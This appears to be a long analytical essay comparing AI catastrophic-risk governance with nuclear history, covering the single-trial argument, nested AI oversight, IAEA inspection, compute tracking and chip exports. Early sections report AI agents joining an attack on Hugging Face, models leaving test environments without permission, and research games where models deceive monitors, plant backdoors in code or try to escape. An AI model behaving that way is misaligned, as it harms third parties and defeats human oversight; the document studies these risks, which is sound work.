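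Better use of existing safeguards might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced attempts to break into computer systems by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own figures, and its staff knew by then what to look for. METR's findings also have limits, because its investigators used often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

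### The single-trial argument

A defective toy does not obstruct its own recall, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, warn of this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI makes a similar case in its essay. The argument can be set out in five premises:

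1. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human survival could defeat any attempt to stop or correct it.
2. Developers can therefore learn safely only from the failures of weaker systems.
3. Those failures teach them how to control a stronger system only if the stronger system fails in the same way.
4. Some failures appear only in a system that has a real chance of taking control.
5. No existing theory allows developers to predict those failures from the behaviour of weaker systems.

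The first system able to take control will also be the first real test of its developers' methods, and if those methods fail, the developers will not get a second attempt.

MIRI supports the fourth premise by comparing a weak system to a person who is given power in a board game and knows they are being watched. The game doesn't show whether that person would abuse great power, because an honest person and a patient schemer would both play nicely. A weak system likewise gains nothing by rebelling, so its good behaviour reveals little about its goals.

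Nuclear weapons have never posed this problem. Governments have set off more than 2,000 of them in tests, and designers could learn from failures because each explosion was too small to threaten the world. A bomb also works the same way in a test as in a war.

The argument's conclusion is weaker than the book's title. It shows that one step must go untested, but that step could still succeed. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt because engineers understood the physics and had tested most of the parts and manoeuvres beforehand. The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth and fifth premises, that the crucial failures are new and that nobody can predict them. MIRI's leaders expect near-certain extinction if governments do not act, but reaching that conclusion also requires assuming that an untested method will almost always fail.

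### Gradual progress

Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Soares for Clearer Thinking, objected that developers had clearly become better at controlling their models between GPT-3 and GPT-5. If that continued, he argued, they might solve the problem before anyone built a superintelligence.

Soares answered that we would see the same improvement whether training makes models care about what their developers want or about something else that happens to produce the same behaviour in training. Only situations unlike training can show which is true, and he thinks the strange cases, such as chatbots that feed delusions, are evidence for the second.

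He is right that good behaviour in familiar conditions proves little, but good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions should then count as evidence. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, in a situation nobody had planned and without the usual safeguards. Their refusal is some evidence for the first theory, just as the 700 agents that joined are evidence for the second.

Another version of the objection is that AI can supervise AI. If progress is gradual, developers can use a model they trust to oversee one slightly more capable, then use that one to oversee the next. Because each step is small, they may never have to deploy a model far more capable than the one overseeing it.

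Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well this would work by having language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. In Debate, a judge reads the arguments of two models and decides which is right. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has put into a program. In Wargames, a third model tells a story in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping.

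The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. They then calculated the chance that a whole chain of overseers would succeed when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give only a 59% chance overall. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were:

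| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the final system was stronger. These results count against the view that small steps are enough, but they come from games, and a model that invents an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. Some of the results also favour the overseers. More capable models were no better at misleading the judge in Debate, or at hiding a working flaw in a program once they had created one. The choice of oversight method therefore matters a great deal, and gradual progress gives developers time to look for good methods.

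### Warnings

The hope that small disasters will come before a large one has some historical support. The discovery of the ozone hole helped governments agree to limit the chemicals responsible. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also writes about AI, accepts that societies have usually dealt with new technologies in this way, but adds that this works only if the technology improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Nielsen also recounts that Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to President Truman, told Truman, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

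The Hugging Face incident provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Within weeks the company had paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and required closer monitoring of its most capable models. But it had failed to act on the earlier signs, and it made these changes only after its agents had broken into another company.

One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this major warning might be the last we get. According to MIRI, that could happen if developers train models not to show dangerous patterns of thought and the models learn to hide them instead. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. That is sensible, but if the next models behave better, the company will need to find out whether the training removed the tendency to misbehave or only the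 signs of it.

We should therefore expect some warnings, which is consistent with the single-trial argument. The argument is about whether developers will learn enough from warnings in systems that people can still switch off to understand a system that people cannot switch off.

### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Nuclear history includes one case in which a single test might have killed everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse, spreading the reaction around the planet. The physicists also considered whether hydrogen in the oceans could fuse in a similar way.

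To find out, they compared the rate at which hot nitrogen produces energy, through collisions and reactions between its nuclei, with the rate at which it loses energy. It loses energy because fast-moving electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses.

Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full argument in 1946. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they collided. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the air became hotter. By their figures, heating enough air to the dangerous range would require the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. The first atomic bomb, detonated in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, contained about six kilograms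 of plutonium.

Teller's paper came a year after the test, but physicists had already done the essential work. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* relies on a 1991 account by Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. The physicists already knew the test could not destroy the world when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would.

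Physicists continued to take the risk seriously. The 1946 paper recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1979 physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has.

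Physicists could settle the question because the danger depended on one comparison between quantities they could estimate. They understood the relevant forces well, and air does not behave differently when someone studies it. Most importantly, they could assume the worst about everything uncertain and still get a safe answer.

Nuclear physicists sometimes made serious mistakes. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll, produced about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The ignition calculation was more trustworthy because it did not depend on getting every reaction right.

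### A Compton constant for AI

Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, supposedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release extremely powerful systems. He and his co-authors call the probability of losing control of such a system the Compton constant. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%.

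The historical figure is doubtful. It comes from a 1959 interview with Compton, and Engels and colleagues, who include Tegmark, call the estimate apocryphal. The physicists' surviving argument compares energy gains with energy losses and contains no such probability.

Publishing a Compton constant would be useful because the company would have to reveal its assumptions. But the number would not have the authority of the wartime calculation, because researchers have no equivalent of the two rates it compared. Worst-case assumptions don't help either, because a system as capable and hostile as possible would cause a catastrophe, and milder assumptions require evidence about the system's goals. Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rates in Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames, but nobody has shown that those games predict what a superintelligence would do.

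In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, a writer who spent much of his career working to reduce nuclear risks draws a different lesson from the Trinity test. He argues that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists building a technology warn that it threatens humanity. He considers the present threat greater than the one in 1945.

The wartime physicists thought they had to determine whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they tested a bomb, and they found a convincing answer. Their success gives AI companies a reason to look for an equally convincing answer about the dangers of a superintelligence before building one, but it doesn't show that they will find it.

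### The danger of power under human control

Nielsen thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to anyone who used it, and that the debate pays too much attention to whether AI will escape control. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking for help making and spreading a deadly virus. A well-designed system would refuse, but militaries, criminals and people who dislike restrictions would have reasons to build systems that wouldn't. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made one published model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

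One such cult was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with more than 10,000 members that tried to bring about the end of the world. In the 1990s it attacked people with the nerve gas sarin, killing and injuring many, but it fell far short of its aim. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

His argument depends on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there is some cheap, easily made technology that would let a few people destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of such a technology. If one exists, a superintelligence that sped up science might find it long before people would have.

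This makes the comparison with weapons more apt, because the harm would begin with a person's decision, as it does with a bomb, and governments would again have to ask who has access. The danger would remain even if the single-trial argument were completely wrong. But superintelligence would be a general-purpose technology, and Nielsen compares it with quantum mechanics, which made both modern electronics and the atomic bomb possible.

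Nielsen also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. His argument therefore supports a comparison with nuclear war more strongly than it supports a prediction that everyone will die.

He also argues that research on making AI obey its developers may increase the danger. Training from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and its success intensified the race to build more powerful systems. This is a fair warning against equating obedience with safety, but a weak reason to abandon the research. If loss of control is also possible, a world without that research would face both dangers, and defenders would also need AI systems that do what they are told.

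Nielsen says he does not know what should replace the present approach, though he favours work on defences and institutions outside the AI companies. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such defences might depend on key materials being hard to get. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed a crude bomb could be alarmingly simple to make, and at least two people later produced plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, probably because enriched uranium and plutonium are so scarce and difficult to obtain.

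## Nuclear inspection and material control as a model for AI

The plutonium and highly enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons are so scarce that governments can track most of the world's supply. Several leaders of AI companies want an international agency to control AI in a similar way, by inspecting the chips that train frontier models. The nuclear system has helped limit the spread of the bomb for more than fifty years, despite serious failures. But it depends on properties of plutonium and uranium that chips only partly share.

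### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons for now, because they had exploded one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any and let the IAEA check that they comply. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from other members, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In *Disarmament by Replacement*, Williams (2026) calls this exchange a "grand bargain" and considers it a foundation of the nuclear order. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

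The IAEA is older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and governments founded it in 1957 to promote civil nuclear technology and, as far as possible, keep it out of weapons programmes.

These two aims can conflict. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada supplied. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of equipment and materials they will sell only under conditions such as inspection.

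### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A country without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes every plant that handles it. Operators record what enters and leaves each plant. Inspectors compare those records with their own measurements, using the formula:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60, it should have 80 left. If inspectors find only 71, nine kilograms are missing.

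The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, and in weapons the share is usually about 90%. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a bomb, and within a year if it would first need enriching.

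Accounting alone cannot always detect whether a significant quantity of plutonium is missing, meaning the roughly 8 kilograms that could be enough for a bomb. A large plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel may process 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals that reveal tampering.

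*The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that nuclear materials also leave distinctive traces, and that a routine inspection can detect tiny amounts. A country that enriches uranium in secret must therefore hide these traces as well as its enrichment machines.

### What inspections have caught and missed

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited only the sites the government had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a research centre the inspectors were visiting. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

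The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can choose to add to their basic obligations. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples. Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

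Inspection failed differently in North Korea, where inspectors caught a false declaration but had no power to stop the programme. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical tests showed that it had done so several times. It tested a bomb in 2006.

In their criticism of the nuclear model for Chatham House, a British policy institute, Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq. They credit the agency with helping to change the behaviour of every country it caught breaking the rules apart from North Korea, "including thus far in Iran". This is generous, since inspectors also missed a reactor that Syria was building and enrichment equipment that Libya had bought on the black market.

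The part about Iran is out of date. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran had already enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade, though it insists its programme is civilian.

A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, partly reprinted in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, argues that people who want to copy the nuclear system for AI overrate it. The essay points out that South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid was ending. The system could not stop India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which were determined to have the bomb.

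The essay also says that Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. That is doubtful for Iraq, because its secret enrichment effort expanded after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

The essay is right that inspection was not the only thing that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them within a decade, and only nine have them today. American pressure on an ally also worked better when inspectors could confirm that the ally had stopped its weapons work. An AI agency could provide similar evidence, but somebody else would have to act on it.

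### The failed review conference of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how well it is working. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that members last agreed on one in 2010. All 191 current members must consent to such a document.

The United States and Iran argued throughout the four weeks of UN nuclear nonproliferation talks. To try to reach an agreement, negotiators cut the draft's statement that Iran had broken its obligations and all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme. They also cut a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. Even this weakened text failed to win agreement, according to Geo News' *UN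 nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Observers disagree about how much the failure reveals. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over a single regional issue and thinks the conferences should not focus on such issues. Williams considers the dispute over Iran a symptom of a much older dispute about when the nuclear powers should disarm. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

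Williams' explanation fits the three failures better, because a different regional issue caused the deadlock each time. The treaty remains in force and inspections continue, since neither depends on a successful conference. The failures are still a warning for anyone designing an unequal treaty on AI, because countries that gave up powerful chips would expect something in return and might support the treaty less if they never got it.

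### Matching the parts

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare the chips that train AI to enriched uranium, because few countries can obtain either in large amounts. The rest of the comparison can be filled in as follows:

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | A bomb contains its plutonium, while a model contains no chips |
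| Enrichment plant | Data centre | The same data centre may also run shopping websites |
| Enrichment | Training | Inspectors can measure enrichment exactly, but not everything a model can do |
| Warhead | Model weights | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Missile or aircraft | Chips and networks that run the model | Customers can rent them by the hour |

In one way, chips are more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than like uranium itself. A chip can train one model after another, just as a centrifuge can make material for one bomb after another.

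If inspectors find all of a country's plutonium and enriched uranium in its civil plants, they know that none of it is in a bomb. Finding all of the country's chips would show them where new models could be trained, but the weights of a dangerous model could already be on a disk somewhere else.

### The case for an AI agency

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect their systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and limit their deployment. The founders wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They suggested tracking the use of compute and energy.

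In a 2024 paper, Sastry, Heim and their co-authors gave the most detailed argument for tracking compute. They observe that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes large projects fairly easy to detect. Officials can deny someone access to chips, because a chip is a physical object that only one person can have at a time. They can also count chips and measure how fast they work. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print their finest circuits, and one company in Taiwan owns most of the factories that use those machines to make AI chips.

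Data and algorithms have none of these properties. They can spread across the internet in minutes, and their owner still has them afterwards. Part of the argument for controlling compute is therefore that nothing else used in training is as easy to control.

Some proposals follow the NPT more closely. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested that only countries with adequate domestic regulation should have access to powerful chips. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has also held up the IAEA as a model, but objects that a nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. But rules for banks or hospitals would not cover a frontier model before its developer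 had sold it to anyone.

### Checking what chips have done

An inspector who counts chips still doesn't know what they are computing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the weights it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a log describing the whole training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would then take records from some of the chips, repeat short stretches of the training and check that the results matched. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model would struggle to produce a log that fitted the records.

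Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer has declared 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a secret project. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 1,000 and catch the project is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so the agency would also have to track chips from the factory onward, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

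In a 2023 report, Mauricio Baker compared verifying AI treaties with the history of verifying nuclear agreements. He concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation is substantial, because engineers need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and governments need to set up at least a partial inspection system early so that they can expand it quickly if they later agree on strict rules.

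Baker's conclusion is encouraging but conditional, and the IAEA is only a partial precedent for it. The agency mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors to some civil plants, but not to their weapons programmes. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China above all, because they had more than two thirds of the world's AI computing supply when Klyman and Piliero wrote. The closer precedent is the arms control treaties under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

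### A threshold that stays still

Another weakness of controlling compute is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

Suppose that training a dangerous ability today takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The last column shows how many chips a developer would need to finish training in 100 days if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100.

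| | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

After three years, a system with the same ability needs only 1/27 as much compute. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would stop covering such a system in the first year, and by the third year the system would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

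The result depends heavily on the halving time, which Epoch AI's researchers thought could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the requirement would fall about sixfold at the slow end of that range and almost 150-fold at the fast end.

The agency could lower the threshold every year, but it would have to watch many more ordinary companies and universities. It would also need much more accurate records. If the world had 10 million of these chips and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could train about three such systems at a time today, and more than 90 at a time after three years.

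Plutonium is easier to control than AI because the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes. A chain reaction needs a certain amount of material, and better design can reduce that amount only so far. The IAEA has used a figure of 8 kilograms since the 1970s. In the 1990s the arms control analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that this was too high because a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about one kilogram. Even if they were right, the IAEA would need to correct its figure only once, by a factor of eight.

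Uranium enrichment became more efficient. A modern centrifuge plant uses about a fiftieth as much electricity as the older gaseous diffusion plants, so it is easier to hide, which made inspection harder. This is the nearest nuclear parallel to better training methods. But a country with efficient centrifuges still has to produce the same few dozen kilograms of enriched uranium for a bomb, and inspectors can still look for that material.

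Control of compute can be useful even if its effect is temporary. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that better methods also help the largest developers, so they will usually discover a dangerous ability before smaller groups can reproduce it. In the example above, governments would have perhaps three years to prepare before an organisation with about a thousand chips could reproduce the ability. That might be enough time to stockpile a vaccine or repair a computer network.

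### Easy nukes

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considered what would happen if nuclear bombs did not require scarce material. He imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered an easy way to set one off. Anyone could then make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard might keep quiet, but other physicists would probably make the same discovery before long. Governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Treaties would not help much either, because they bind governments, and any angry individual could build this bomb. Bostrom thought people would have to accept extremely intrusive surveillance or see their cities destroyed.

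The world is safer because a nuclear bomb requires a material that is hard to make. Physicists did not know in advance that it would, and Bostrom regards this as luck. The declarations, seals and significant quantities used in nuclear inspection came later, and they all depend on the material being hard to make.

AI is currently somewhere between real nuclear weapons, which need scarce material, and a hypothetical weapon that anyone could make from glass and a battery. Few organisations can afford the data centre needed to train a frontier model, but training a model of a given capability takes fewer resources every year. How far this trend will go is unknown. Superintelligence may always need far more compute than a small group can buy, in which case controls on chips could keep working. It is also possible that the first superintelligence will need an enormous data centre but later ones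 will not.

### Copies, companies and uses

The strongest objection to using nuclear controls as a model for AI is Klyman and Piliero's point about copying. They accept that governments can control who trains the most advanced models, but think it will be nearly impossible to stop those models from spreading afterwards. They note that many models only a generation behind the best are free to download.

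Nuclear accounting depends on material not being in two places at once. If somebody steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, the next inventory will be 8 kilograms short. If somebody copies a model's weights, the original file is still there. An agency could therefore use material accounting for chips but not for weights. It would need to act before a developer finished training a dangerous model or published it. Control over chips would still limit how many copies a thief could run, which matters more for a large project than for a single crime.

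The objection that private companies lead AI development is weaker. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments only two. But private companies also own nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them because their governments have agreed to it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants too. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing a solution from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

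Companies do create a practical problem, because they have strong reasons to look for gaps in the rules. Klyman and Piliero accuse Nvidia of repeatedly getting around American export controls. Chips, unlike plutonium, can be redesigned to fall outside a legal definition, and Nvidia openly designed new ones just below the legal limits, which was lawful until officials changed the limits.

A third objection is that AI has no clear line between peaceful and harmful use. A system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero say that nuclear technology does have such a line, since a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. This is partly true, but France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Enriching uranium to 4%,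 a typical level for reactor fuel, takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%.

Nuclear inspectors manage the overlap between civilian and military uses by measuring how enriched the uranium is. No similar measurement exists for AI, so an agency that knew exactly how much compute a developer had used would still have to test the model's behaviour. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also finds traditional arms control a poor fit for AI that matches human abilities in general. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The cartel's members would have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

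Klyman and Piliero would rather regulate countries' behaviour than limit what they possess. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but agreed to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could similarly report accidents with AI or announce large training runs. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than a limit on chips, but promises about behaviour can be hard to check. Klyman and Piliero cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to hack for commercial secrets, which American officials accused China of breaking within a few years.

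### No Hiroshima for AI

Afina and Lewis argue that fear of nuclear war motivated governments to create the IAEA and the NPT, and that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki justified that fear. In 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Like *Scientific American*, they complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

They apply a looser standard to nuclear weapons. They write that fewer than 100 of these weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation, but even the worst war that Xia and colleagues modelled, with thousands of warheads, left about a billion survivors. The claim that a nuclear war could end humanity also goes beyond what anyone has observed.

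The *Foreign Affairs* essay accepts that the risks are serious but agrees that they are hard to act on without an event like Hiroshima. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, describes recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The essay argues that such incidents probably will not create lasting political pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused widespread damage. It adds that waiting for an event that would create that pressure is too dangerous.

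History partly supports the view that countries agree to controls only after a disaster. Yet even Hiroshima did not lead quickly to agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, and the NPT took effect almost 25 years after the bombing. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, and each also wanted to stop its allies and enemies from getting the bomb. The United States and China could develop a similar shared interest without a disaster, since neither would want a terrorist group to have a dangerous model.

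Afina and Lewis suggest other institutions as models, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments. A similar body for AI could help build the missing agreement about the technology's dangers. It could prepare for an agency like the IAEA but not replace one, because it would not carry out inspections.

### Selling chips to China

The comparison between chips and nuclear material has most directly influenced the dispute over chip exports. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States to refuse to sell advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, after the Trump administration decided to allow some sales, he compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He repeated the comparison that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

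Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects such comparisons. He said in May 2025 that the American controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has argued that the Chinese military would avoid depending on American chips, since the United States could cut off the supply at any time. When Anthropic supported stricter controls that spring and described how smugglers moved chips, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales".

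Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use them.

Amodei's comparison of selling chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons exaggerates what the buyer receives. North Korea could use a finished warhead at once, while a buyer of chips would still have to train a model and might use them only to recommend videos. Centrifuges are a closer parallel because, like chips, they have civil uses and let the buyer produce something dangerous later. Amodei's argument does not depend on the warhead comparison. If enough chips could produce a superintelligence, a government would have good reason to control their sale even though a chip is not a weapon.

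Huang's argument about Chinese chips has a nuclear precedent too, since refusing to sell nuclear equipment has sometimes encouraged countries to build their own. Pakistan and India developed large programmes under export restrictions, but the restrictions made those programmes slower and more expensive. Whether a delay is worthwhile for AI depends on what governments do with the time and how far behind Chinese chip makers would otherwise be.

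The NPT gives countries access to nuclear technology in exchange for accepting inspection, but neither side is proposing this for AI. An equivalent would let China buy chips if inspectors could check where they were and what they were being used to train. That would be difficult to arrange. In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement opposing "kill switches" and "backdoors" in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A chip that only recorded its own work would be less intrusive, but a few days before the statement, Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia over fears that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely.

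## Nuclear rivalry and deterrence as a model for AI

International inspection requires rivals to agree, and for much of the nuclear age the United States and the Soviet Union did not. They competed instead, and each tried to deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate with its own weapons. Writers on AI draw on that rivalry to suggest what the United States and China, or competing companies, should do about superintelligence. Some study the 1940s, when scientists tried to keep their research secret and diplomats sought international ownership of nuclear technology. Others want to repeat the wartime race for the bomb or copy the stalemate that followed.

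### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In 1934 Leo Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction. By 1936, according to AI Impacts, he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, studied his efforts for possible lessons about advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. She found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military to it.

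After German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938, Leo Szilard realised that it might sustain a chain reaction and asked other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a military project (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

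Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German programme, but that this may have made little difference because the programme fell far behind for other reasons. The history of graphite supports both parts of her conclusion. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow neutrons, and very pure graphite works well. German scientists measured it wrongly, rejected it and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish the American graphite results, which might have revealed the mistake. But Soviet physicists published similar results in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently overlooked them.

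Grace's study is encouraging about foresight, because Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction and the bomb years in advance. It is less encouraging about voluntary secrecy, because only a few teams worked on fission in early 1939, and one team's refusal to keep its results secret was enough to inform the rest of the world. Far more people do AI research today, and many of them publish their work on principle.

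### Espionage at Los Alamos

Secrecy also failed inside the American bomb project. The Soviet Union, then an American ally, recruited scientists and technicians who sympathised with communism or believed that sharing the bomb would benefit the world. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports that, by common estimates, they sped up the Soviet programme by one to two years.

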